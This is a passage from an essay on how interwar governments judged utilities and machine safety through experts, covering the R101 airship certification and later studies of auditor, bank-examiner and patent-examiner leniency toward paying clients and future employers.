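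James Landis, who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, went further in *The Administrative Process* (1938). He argued that regulating an industry requires detailed knowledge of how it operates, which people acquire by working on the same problem all year, every year. A commission can work this way, but legislators can't, and judges see an industry only through the cases that happen to reach them. Landis therefore wanted courts to leave most questions of fact to the commission and rule mainly on questions of law. Under his approach, the New York commission's valuation in the telephone cases would have stood unless it rested on a legal error, and the master and the judges would not have made their own.

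Roscoe Pound, Landis's predecessor as dean of Harvard Law School, thought this gave officials too much power. In a 1938 report for the American Bar Association, he said that administrative agencies tended to decide cases without a proper hearing, rely on preconceived opinions or on information the parties never saw, and combine the jobs of investigator, prosecutor and judge. He called the result administrative absolutism. If courts deferred to an agency because of its expertise, nobody could find out when the experts were wrong.

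The Supreme Court had decided a similar case the year before. In *Ohio Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1937), the state commission had valued the company's property as of 1925 and adjusted the figure for later years using price trends. It took the trends from sources it had not put in evidence and refused to let the company see or challenge them. The Court unanimously threw out the commission's order. Firms usually know more than their regulators, but here the company had no way to check the commission's trends, even though they may have been accurate.

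Pound's objection does not refute Cooke, because a state can hire its own engineers and still make them show their work to the other side. However, this openness can prolong cases. Cross-examination caught the phantom pavement in the Los Angeles telephone case, but it also helped fill 37,000 pages of testimony in New York. Landis wanted to escape that kind of litigation, much of which Pound regarded as the only check on official error.

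Landis later lost some of his confidence in commissions. According to Ritchie, in *Reforming the Regulatory Process*, he held to the ideal of an all-wise commission until he chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, and then represented a party before it as a lawyer. Full-time attention to an industry had not produced the expert judgement he had expected.

### Prudent investment

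Brandeis wanted a rule that needed less expertise. He set it out in *Missouri ex rel. Southwestern Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Service Commission* (1923), in which the Court reversed a Missouri rate order because the commission had given too little weight to the rise in prices. Brandeis agreed that the rates were too low, but he rejected the Court's reasoning and the idea of fair value itself. He argued that investors devote money to the public service, not particular poles and wires, and that the Constitution therefore entitles them to the chance of a fair return on the money prudently invested, whatever it would cost to rebuild the plant.

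Suppose a telephone company spent $2 million on an exchange in 1912 and $1 million on an extension in 1920, and its customers have since paid $600,000 through their bills towards depreciation. The rate base is

2.0 + 1.0 − 0.6 = $2.4 million,

and a 6% return is $144,000 a year. An accountant can compare the first two figures with contracts, invoices and payrolls, and can draw those records at random just as an official can draw wagons from an inventory. An appraiser using reproduction cost would have to estimate present wages and prices, how a contractor would organise the work, and whether it would have to dig up streets that had no pavement when the company laid its cables. Later price changes don't alter the accountant's answer, so the commission only has to add new spending and subtract new depreciation each year.

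The rule depends on good accounts. Brandeis pointed out that few existed when the Court decided *Smyth v. Ames* in 1898, which made estimating present value more attractive. Prices had also been falling, and Nebraska's lawyers, including William Jennings Bryan, argued for reproduction cost because it would give the railways a lower value. The utilities took up the same argument once prices rose.

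By the 1920s many commissions required companies to keep their books in a standard form, and Spurr counted uniform accounting among the commissions' achievements. But standard books could still contain inflated figures. Suppose one company builds a plant for $10 million and sells it to an affiliate for $15 million. The affiliate has a genuine receipt for $15 million, although nobody has built anything new. In the 1930s federal regulators began to require utilities to record a plant's cost to the company that first put it to public use, here $10 million, and to show the other $5 million separately.

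Even with honest books, the commission would have to make some judgements. Western Electric's invoices for telephone equipment were real, but it was selling to sister companies, so the invoices could not prove that the price was fair. In *Smith v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1930), the Supreme Court called for findings on what the equipment had cost Western Electric and whether its profit was reasonable. Depreciation also remained contentious because it depended on an estimate of how long a plant would last.

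The word "prudent" was also hard to apply. Suppose a company builds a power station for 100,000 customers and only 60,000 ever arrive. Whether that was imprudent depends on what the company could have known at the time and what else it could have built, and an accountant is poorly placed to judge either. Brandeis argued that commissions should presume an investment was reasonable unless someone showed otherwise, and should exclude only spending that was dishonest or obviously wasteful. This spares the commission a lot of engineering analysis, but a mediocre design that cost 20% too much will probably go into the rate base. It also gives the company little reason to avoid such a design, because it earns a return on the extra 20%.

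The utilities' main objection to prudent investment was inflation. An investor who put $1,000 into a utility before the war at 6% received $60 a year. After the wartime rise in prices, that $60 bought only about what $30 had bought before. Basing rates on prudent investment would keep the payment at $60, while basing them on reproduction cost would raise it. Brandeis answered that a fair return must include an allowance for risk and be enough to attract new capital, so a commission could respond to inflation by adjusting the rate of return. That seems right to me for new investors, but those who bought in before the inflation would have to rely on the commission's sense of fairness.

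Some economists preferred present costs for a different reason. They thought prices should reflect what it costs to supply a service now. *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Company*, the government's 1943 brief, acknowledges that Harry Gunnison Brown and Willard Graham defended replacement cost in some form. But it quotes James Bonbright, an authority on valuation, as saying that even they rejected the courts' version of "value". Arthur Hadley, a former president of Yale, said the only economist he could recall who agreed with the courts was dead.

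The government wrote that brief for the Hope Natural Gas case, which ended the constitutional requirement. Hope produced and bought gas in West Virginia and sold it wholesale to companies in Ohio and Pennsylvania. The Federal Power Commission ordered Hope to cut its rates by at least $3.6 million a year. Hope had estimated that reproducing its property would cost $97 million. The commission gave that estimate no weight. It started from an original cost of about $52 million, deducted depreciation and depletion, made some additions, and arrived at a rate base of $33.7 million. In January 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the order five to three.

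Justice William O. Douglas wrote that a rate order should be judged by its effect, not the method behind it. Investors could not complain that rates yielded too little on "fair value" if those rates let the company operate successfully, keep its credit and attract capital. The law professor Robert Hale, whom the brief quotes, had urged much the same test in 1938. The decision left commissions free to choose a method rather than requiring them to use prudent investment, and some states kept using fair value for decades.

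Even in *Hope*, the accounts did not settle every dispute. The company put its original cost at almost $70 million, nearly $18 million more than the commission did. Most of the difference was money that Hope had undoubtedly spent but had charged to operating expenses, including $12.6 million for drilling wells before 1923. The commission refused to add this to the rate base, reasoning that customers should not pay for the same item twice, which was a question of fairness that an expert on drilling could not have resolved.

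Accounting can hide such choices. Covaleski, Dirsmith and Samuel (1995), in *The Use of Accounting Information in Governmental Regulation and Public Administration*, trace utility regulation to John R. Commons, a Wisconsin economist who held that property has no intrinsic value for an expert to discover, and that people must settle on a "reasonable" value through negotiation and law. Covaleski and his co-authors argue that accounting nonetheless helped to make political decisions look objective. This warning applies to the well-drilling costs, but even more strongly to reproduction cost, which hid the same kinds of choice among thousands of engineering estimates.

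A simpler rule did not guarantee quick decisions either. In 1954 the Supreme Court made the Federal Power Commission responsible for the prices charged by thousands of gas producers, and the commission tried to calculate each producer's costs. Landis wrote in a 1960 report to President-elect Kennedy that the commission would not catch up with its cases until 2043, even with three times the staff.

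### Public operation as a yardstick

Other reformers doubted that regulation could work. Covaleski and colleagues quote Richard Ely, the economist who brought Commons to Wisconsin, recalling in 1931 that he had once seen regulation as a source of great evil, because companies might gain control of the agencies meant to control them. Critics now call this regulatory capture. The obvious alternative was public ownership, and utility executives took the threat seriously. Los Angeles had taken over an electric company's properties in the city in 1917. Robert describes how utilities responded by training clerks to be courteous and having employees sell shares to customers, who might then vote against a public takeover.

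In a campaign speech in Portland, Oregon, in September 1932, Franklin Roosevelt said that private companies should go on supplying most electricity, but that federal power projects in four parts of the country would each serve as a "yardstick" to prevent extortion. Congress created the largest of these projects, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), in May 1933. David Lilienthal, who ran its power programme, had been on the Wisconsin commission when it began its long investigation of Wisconsin Telephone.

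The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) would have to buy turbines, string wires and hire engineers, so it would know what these cost without asking a company. It charged households three cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 kilowatt-hours each month and less after that. Fifty kilowatt-hours cost $1.50, compared with about $2.75 at the national average price of roughly five and a half cents. A commission could then ask a private company why its customers paid so much more.

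The companies replied that the comparison was unfair, and they had a strong case. The TVA got its capital from the federal government, paid less in tax and did not need to make a profit. Its dams also controlled floods and made the river navigable, so it charged only part of their cost to electricity. Suppose a dam costs $40 million and generates 400 million kilowatt-hours a year. If a public body assigns half the cost to power and pays 3.5% for its capital, the capital charge is

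$40 million × 0.5 × 0.035 ÷ 400 million = 0.175 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A private company that has to recover the whole cost of the same dam and turbines at 7% needs 0.7 cents, four times as much.

An accountant can correct for some of this. Interest and taxes appear in the books, so a commission can add what a private company would have paid. The shared cost of a dam is harder to divide. Power, navigation and flood control all need the same structure, and no measurement shows how much of its cost belongs to each. The TVA's engineers and accountants could defend one division as reasonable, and the companies' experts could defend another, much as they had done with going value.

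The yardstick worked better as a test of demand. Many utility managers had assumed that households would not use enough extra electricity to make large price cuts profitable. After the TVA cut prices, its customers used far more, and when neighbouring private companies lowered their rates, their sales rose too. Some of the increase came from the economy's recovery from the worst of the Depression. Still, the public experiment provided information about demand that no audit of the companies' books could have found, because the companies had not tried such low prices.

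Soviet Russia went much further and took over its industry, but it still needed the engineers who had worked there before the revolution. In *The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government* (1918), Lenin defended paying them very high salaries. He admitted that this compromised the principle that officials should earn no more than workers, but thought the country could not do without the engineers' knowledge. State ownership removed the private firm's profit motive and its right to keep secrets, but officials still could not judge the engineers' work themselves. In the Shakhty trial of 1928, the government accused 53 coal industry engineers and managers of sabotage, relying heavily on confessions, and executed five of them. It was also training new engineers from working-class families, many of whom had to learn from the specialists it distrusted.

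## How did interwar states judge whether machines were safe?

Interwar governments also had to decide whether trains, airships and aeroplanes were safe. Mistakes about these machines killed people, unlike the disagreement of more than $200 million between the owners and regulators of the New York telephone system. Governments relied on different experts. Britain's railway inspectors came from the army. The engineers who built the airship R101 worked for the Air Ministry, which also certified it. American aircraft makers did most of the engineering analysis themselves and sent it to a small federal office. From 1937 Britain gave responsibility for civil aircraft to a board on which the makers had seats.

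### Army officers on the railways

When Parliament set up railway inspection in 1840, most people in Britain who understood railways worked for a railway company. The Act barred anyone who had held a post in one during the previous year from becoming an inspector. It provided for an inspector general and two inspecting officers, according to *Railway Inspectorate; RI Series Files*, a catalogue entry from Britain's National Archives. The government turned to the Royal Engineers, the army's engineering corps. The LMS Society's history of the inspectorate names Lieutenant-Colonel Sir Frederick Smith as the first of these officers and Major Rose, who retired in 1988, as the last. Steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)* notes that virtually all the inspecting officers between them were also Royal Engineers.

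The inspecting officers knew about bridges and earthworks, but much less about running trains. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the Great Western Railway's engineer, told a parliamentary committee in 1841 that railway engineers could judge better than any inspecting officer what safety required, and were keener to provide it. He was probably right about ability at the time, but his claim about motives is harder to accept, because a company's engineer also answered to directors who disliked spending money.

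The inspectors had the most power before a line opened. A company had to give a month's notice, and an inspector who found the works incomplete or dangerous could have the opening postponed. Once the line was open, inspectors could mostly only make recommendations. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, forbids them to "exercise any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". The same Act gave them formal powers to investigate accidents and suggest remedies, according to *175 years making Britain's railways safer*, a history by today's regulator, the Office of Rail and Road.

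Inspectors had no power to enforce their recommendations, so a company could ignore one for years. They had long urged companies to fit continuous automatic brakes, which act on every carriage and come on by themselves if the train divides. In June 1889 an excursion train without them stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could pull the others to the top. The rear carriages, left with only a handbrake, ran back down the hill into the next train. ORR puts the toll at 80 dead and 260 injured. Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains that year.

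Accident inquiries also taught the inspectors what they had not learned in the army. A company's engineer saw mainly his own company's failures, while an inspector investigated accidents on different railways. In May 1915, at Quintinshill near the Scottish border, signalmen forgot a train standing outside their signal box and let a troop train run into it. More than 200 people died, many in a fire fed by the gas that lit the carriages. The inquiry led to electric lighting, fire-resistant coaches and wider use of track circuits, which detect a train through the rails and keep the signals behind it at stop.

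Learning from train accidents required many similar trains and regular accidents, most of them small. Britain had only two large new airships in 1930, and the first serious accident to one of them ended the programme.

### How R101 got its certificate

In 1924 the British government decided to build two airships to the same specification, for long routes to India and Canada. A subsidiary of Vickers, the engineering company, built R100 under contract. The Air Ministry's Royal Airship Works at Cardington built R101. *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015) reconstructs what happened at Cardington, largely from letters and official files.

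The Ministry relied on outside experts as well as its own engineers. After an earlier British airship, R38, broke up in the air in 1921, an expert panel wrote new rules on structural strength. The Ministry then engaged two professors, Leonard Bairstow and Alfred Pippard, to check both designs. Neither worked at Cardington, although Bairstow had served in the Ministry's aeroplane design department until 1920. Their work was slow. In May 1929 the Air Secretary told the House of Commons that they had practically finished examining R100 but had not yet reported (Hansard 1929). Their subject was also new. The engineer and novelist Nevil Shute Norway, who worked on R100, recalled that so little theory existed about the forces on an airship's hull that engineers had to develop it from first principles (Norway 1933).

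R101 was far too heavy. According to official inquiry figures in *Cause of the Loss of R.101* (1931), it could lift 35 tons of fuel, crew and load instead of the specified 60. Its builders at Cardington enlarged the gasbags and then, in the summer of 1930, cut the airship in two and added a 45-foot bay to hold more hydrogen.

The enlarged bags rubbed against the frame. Vincent Richmond, the chief designer, calculated that the airship would lose about a ton of lift in 12 hours for each square inch of holes. In July a Cardington inspector called McWade wrote to the Air Ministry that nuts and bolts were wearing holes in the bags despite padding, and that he could not recommend another permit to fly until somebody solved the problem (Evening Post, *Loss of R101*, 1930). McWade's superior referred the letter to Reginald Colmore, who ran the airship programme, and accepted Colmore's assurance that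 more padding would be enough. The Ministry thus let the head of the programme decide whether an inspector's complaint about his own airship was serious.

The lengthened airship had one trial flight. Its captain, Carmichael Irwin, wanted 24 hours in the air, much of it at high speed, and then a full structural inspection. Gratton (2014) found in *Flight Testing the Titanic* that the flight on 1 October lasted 16 hours and 51 minutes and that nobody carried out the inspection. Bairstow reported the same day that the ship met the airworthiness requirements. The Daily Telegraph (Napier) (1930) reported that the Director of Civil Aviation, Sir Sefton Brancker, issued the certificate on 2 October. R101 left for India on the evening of 4 October and crashed near Beauvais in France soon after two the next morning. The fire killed 48 of the 54 people on board.

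Bairstow had checked the ship's strength using information from the Royal Airship Works. He told the inquiry he was surprised how much the loads now differed from those in the original design. He and Pippard had apparently not finished a full written report on the lengthened ship. Sir William Jowitt, the Air Ministry's own counsel, said there had been a lack of liaison with the designers. He said Bairstow had reported on the airship as he thought it was and not as it was, according to the Hawera Star's *Inquiry Resumed* (1930). Even an expert, impartial assessor who depends on the builder for facts can approve a design that differs from the machine actually built.

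### What the inquiry found

Sir John Simon, a lawyer and politician, led the inquiry with two assessors: John Moore-Brabazon, a pioneer pilot, and Charles Inglis, a professor of engineering. They heard 42 witnesses in ten days. Bairstow and the National Physical Laboratory then did calculations and wind-tunnel tests for them. So Bairstow, one of the men who had passed the ship, helped to explain its loss, probably because Britain had few other people who could do the work.

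Simon (1931), in *Report of the R.101 inquiry*, concluded that the airship had lost a large amount of gas from one or more of the forward bags, probably after its outer cover tore near the nose. The structure, which Bairstow and Pippard had checked, did not break in the air, and the disaster began in parts that their strength calculations did not cover. Staff at Cardington had found much of the original cover rotten and replaced most of it, but not all.

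McWade was not clearly right about the cause. Gratton puts the ship's leakage after the last changes at 20,000 to 30,000 cubic feet a day. A thousand cubic feet of hydrogen lifts about 70 pounds, so in seven and a half hours of flight the ship would have lost, at most,

30,000 × (7.5 ÷ 24) ÷ 1,000 × 70 ≈ 660 pounds,

or 0.3 of a ton. That was too little to bring down a ship of 150 tons, which fits the inquiry's view that something failed suddenly. But the storm rolled the ship more than its engineers expected, which may have worn the bags faster, and nobody in the control car survived to say what happened. McWade testified that the padding was satisfactory before the ship left, but that the bags still pressed on the frame. Simon asked whether he would have granted the certificate, and he said no.

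### American manufacturers and federal inspectors

The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 told the Commerce Secretary, then Herbert Hoover, both to promote air travel and to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, according to *The First Federal Aviation Inspector*, a history by the present regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch wrote its first rules after many conferences with manufacturers, operators, pilots and the armed forces, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. Hoover had urged the utility commissions' engineers to cooperate in the same way.

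A manufacturer that planned to build many copies of an aeroplane could apply for a type certificate covering all of them. *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate* explains the procedure. The company submitted drawings, a description of the materials and engine, and a stress analysis, which compares the load on each part with the load it can bear. The engineer responsible had to sign the analysis, and the company had to swear to the application. If the Branch's engineers approved the papers, an inspector visited the factory to check that the aeroplane matched them. A company pilot and then a federal inspector flew it. Once it had the certificate, the company filed a sworn statement every quarter that it had not departed from the approved design.

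This saved the Branch a great deal of work. If a company built 100 identical aeroplanes, the Branch could study one design, whereas it had to test each machine if the company did not want a type certificate. The weak point was the stress analysis. An inspector could see whether a wing spar matched the drawing, but a company engineer had calculated whether the spar was strong enough. A few hours of test flying were more likely to reveal poor handling than a crack that took years to grow.

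The Branch was short of staff and money. John Hosch, who had graduated in engineering two years earlier, signed the first certificate in March 1927, for the Buhl Airster biplane. The Branch took 57 days to approve the plane and issued 21 type certificates that year. In October it published a handbook of minimum engineering standards to speed up approvals, which let its engineers compare an application with a written standard instead of judging each design from scratch. At first, field inspectors who had other duties enforced the rules, according to the FAA's account of the Branch's early legal work.

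The Branch's inspectors could fly the product, an advantage the railway commissions lacked when they argued over reproduction cost. In April 1927 the Branch bought three aircraft for inspection work, according to FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*. Two were Buhl Airsters, bought from the first company the Branch had certified.

### Britain's Air Registration Board

Britain moved the job of judging airworthiness further from the state. In 1934 a committee under Lord Gorell recommended transferring this work for civil aircraft from the Air Ministry, a mainly military department, to an autonomous board. There was a precedent in shipping, where Lloyd's Register, a private body, had long inspected ships to standards that owners and insurers both accepted. Parliament allowed the change in 1936, and the Air Registration Board began work in 1937. Manufacturers, airlines and insurers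 had seats on it, alongside independent members.

This differed from simple self-regulation because insurers had to pay when an insured aircraft crashed. They therefore had a reason to ask for another test of a doubtful design that its manufacturer might want to approve quickly. But an insurer can also accept a higher risk and charge a higher premium, which doesn't make the passenger any safer.

Although the industry had seats on the Board, the Board still drew on people whom the state had trained. Its chief technical officer in 1938–39 was Harold Roxbee Cox, who had started on the R101 design team and later worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's research centre.

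### Who could refuse?

R101 had many expert engineers, but hardly any of them had the power to stop it. In private notes for the inquiry, Moore-Brabazon complained that the Air Ministry had "no over-riding power of veto" over Cardington. He wanted someone strong and independent enough to stop a project that was politically desirable but not technically ready.

Nominally, the Ministry already had a candidate in Air Marshal Hugh Dowding. He became responsible for research and supply on 31 August 1930, five weeks before the crash, and Colmore reported to him. But Dowding had no practical experience of airships and thought it best to take Colmore's advice whenever it seemed reasonable. He did notice that the trial had not included a run at full power and asked for one early in the voyage to India, but it apparently never took place. A veto would not have helped him much, because he depended on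 Colmore to tell him when to use it. Unlike Dowding, McWade knew enough to object, but he could not enforce his objection.

Political pressure made this worse, though witnesses disagreed about how much. Lord Thomson, the Air Secretary, wanted to fly to India and be back in London by 20 October, during a conference of the Empire's governments. He had publicly promised to put safety first. According to the Evening Post's *Inquiry Ends*, a colleague testified that Colmore would not have run risks even under pressure from Thomson. Gratton found that officials softened their worries each time they passed them upwards, so Thomson heard only mild concern. Thomson, Brancker, Colmore and Richmond were all on board and died. They must have believed the ship was safe enough, so there is a case for an independent judge even when builders are honest and careful with other people's lives.

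American accident investigators had a similar problem. The Bureau of Air Commerce, formerly the Aeronautics Branch, ran the radio beacons that guided airliners and also investigated crashes. In May 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The Bureau put much of the blame on the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the Bureau's beacons. The Bureau's staff surely knew more about beacons than the senators did, but they were judging their own equipment. In 1938 Congress gave accident investigation to a separate Air Safety Board. President Roosevelt abolished it two years later and moved its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules.

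## Do experts with ties to an industry judge it more leniently?

In the interwar rate cases, the fees companies paid may have swayed their appraisers, or the companies may have looked for engineers who already favored high valuations. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to compare the same expert's work under different arrangements, or different experts' judgments of the same thing. Economists have since done this with pollution auditors in India and with bank and patent examiners in the United States.

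### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Until recently, the factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had strong formal safeguards. Every audit team needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

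*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At the price factories paid, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

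The researchers and the board then ran an experiment with all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they put a randomly chosen half of the plants under a new scheme with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
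- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old scheme, whose auditors had not been warned that anyone might check their readings. The researchers could then compare the auditor's reading with the college's for the same pollutant at the same plant. This table shows how many readings of particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys were just within the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

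| Scheme | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old scheme reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but the repeat checks found that only 41% did. The auditors seem to have picked numbers just low enough to pass. Across all pollutants, they were 29 percentage points more likely than the colleges to record a legal reading. The new scheme cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

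Differences in skill can't explain this. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both schemes at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two schemes and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a plant under the new one. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they did it more honestly when the client no longer chose them and someone might repeat their work.

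Plants under the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

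Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because the board seldom took strong action over smaller violations, so a truthful audit gave other plants little reason to change. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity or water in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%.

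The four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay, the last of the four, began. This hints that accuracy pay had an effect, but the comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody checked them, and a randomly assigned auditor could hardly do the work for a fee that didn't cover its cost.

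The trial gives no estimate of how well random assignment works without the rest of the package, which matters for anyone who copies only some of it. According to 3ie (2019), the organisation that supported the study, Gujarat's board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing projects to which they have personal or financial links. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid, and leave fees to later guidelines.

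The whole package is also harder to use when a measurement cannot be repeated. A college could visit a factory ten days after the auditor and take another sample from the same outflow. Nobody could check a claim that a new airship will survive a storm in this way, so a regulator could not tie an assessor's pay to accuracy. It could still choose the assessor and pay them from a common pool, which would remove the client's power to reward a favourable report. The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer hires its own auditor.

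Weaker evidence from other industries points the same way. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit, when the same auditor had been there before, and when the team had less training. This pattern fits the view that training helps auditors find problems, while payment and familiarity make them less likely to report what they find. It isn't proof of bias, because factories that pay for their own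 audits may be better run.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Experts can be lenient for reasons other than payment. State-chartered American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and the law requires the two to take turns examining many of these banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same bank under the same rules. The timetable determined which examiners came, so federal examiners could not have looked stricter just because they visited worse banks.

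Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, according to the published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*. State examiners then reversed some of the downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks whose state examiners were relatively lenient were also more likely to get into severe trouble later, so the federal examiners' lower ratings seem to have reflected real problems, at least partly.

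In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues wrote that regulatory capture could explain some of the differences. By April 2013, they had found no support for corruption as a cause, including the hope of a job in banking. They thought instead that state supervisors cared more about the local economy and had different staff and budgets. Concern about the local damage from a bank's failure can make a supervisor as lenient as the hope of a job at the bank.

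The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), sent comments on the early version of the study to its four researchers, two of whom worked at Federal Reserve Banks. The Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors in the comparison, so those two may have had divided loyalties. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the fixed rotation left the researchers little room to choose a comparison that favored the Federal Reserve.

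### Two ways to impress a future employer

An official who hopes to join the industry could go easy on it to win favor, or be strict to show his skill. For example, a law firm that defends companies against a regulator might well want to hire the regulator's lawyer who was hardest to defend against.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested these explanations on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets. They call the first "rent seeking" and the second "human capital", meaning skill that an employer will pay for.

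If rent seeking is common, officials who later leave for the industry should be more lenient than those who stay, especially towards likely employers and when those employers are hiring. If the human capital explanation is right, officials who leave should be at least as strict as their colleagues, because a reputation for weak work would not get them hired.

The best test so far comes from the United States Patent and Trademark Office, which records each decision and who made it, though its decisions aren't about safety. An examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers. Inventors usually hire law firms to file and argue their applications, and these firms like to recruit examiners. After two years an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. The cover sheet on the office's letters prominently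 shows the names of both the examiner and the law firm, so the examiner knows which firm a decision affects and the firm knows which examiner made it.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million patent decisions to examiners' later jobs. The patent office sends each application to a group of specialists in its technology, where it goes more or less at random to one examiner. This largely prevents examiners from picking easy cases from firms they like. The study also adjusts for some examiners being generous to everyone and some law firms filing better applications.

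After these adjustments, examiners were still 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant a patent if the law firm that filed the application later hired them. The office granted 63 of every 100 applications on average, so a firm with that record would get about 71 or 72 from an examiner it later hired. In simpler comparisons, the difference was as high as 11.9 points.

An examiner might have been impressed by a firm's work and applied there because of it. In that case, the good applications would have caused the job move instead of the other way round. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that this story would not predict:

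- Examiners also favoured law firms that never hired them but were in the same postal district as the one that did. The difference was 5 points, over half as large.
- The favour to future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong private job growth and 7.4 in weak years.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near the university they had attended, and tended to take jobs near it too. Examiners who stayed showed no such preference, so simple loyalty to the old place is an unlikely explanation.

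Examiners normally make applicants narrow their claims by adding qualifications, about 65 words to the shortest independent claim. They required roughly 12 to 14 fewer words from a firm that later hired them. Later patents also cited the favoured patents 21–27% less often than others, and citations are a common, if rough, measure of an invention's quality. If the firm had simply filed better applications, its patents should not have been cited less.

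This is strong evidence for leniency towards future employers, though nearly all of these employers were law firms rather than the companies that owned the inventions. The leniency doesn't require a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that examiners may just avoid annoying people they will soon want a favour from.

Yet the examiners who left were competent. Later patents cited the ones they granted 6–9% more often than those their colleagues granted, excluding patents granted to future or likely employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann interpret this cautiously, but say it should make regulators hesitate before restricting which jobs staff can take after leaving. They also cite two studies of credit-rating analysts who joined companies they had rated. In both, the analysts had been slightly generous to their future employers, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in one study. In the other,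 the analysts who moved were more accurate overall.

### The strict lawyers at the SEC

The SEC study reached the opposite conclusion. Its published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, covers 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The overall results favour the human capital explanation, with some evidence of rent seeking. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which covers an early version, reports that lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had been stricter, in that they were more likely to refer cases to the Justice Department or to name a chief executive as a defendant.

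Critics doubted that the study showed much. Hayes (2015), in her *Discussion of "The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes"*, questioned how the researchers had measured both the lawyers' incentives and the strictness of enforcement, and thought the limitations too great for meaningful conclusions. Michael Smallberg, of a watchdog group called the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), pointed out in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C* that the study looked only at cases that had reached litigation, while former SEC staff were in contact with current staff long before that. The study would therefore miss any investigation that the SEC dropped because of a friendly call.

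The SEC and patent results may not conflict as much as they seem to. The SEC study compared lawyers who left for defence firms with other lawyers, but it did not show how those who left had treated the particular firms that hired them. The patent study did examine this, and found examiners who generally did good work but made exceptions for future employers. SEC lawyers could have done the same without it showing up in the averages.

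Government lawyers and patent examiners also benefit from different behaviour. A lawsuit is public, and the firm on the other side can see how well a government lawyer argues it. An examiner who rejects a patent application shows outsiders little skill and creates more work for the law firm that filed it. If this explains the difference, strictness should help an official's career most where outsiders can watch the work and an employer wants the same skill for its own side.

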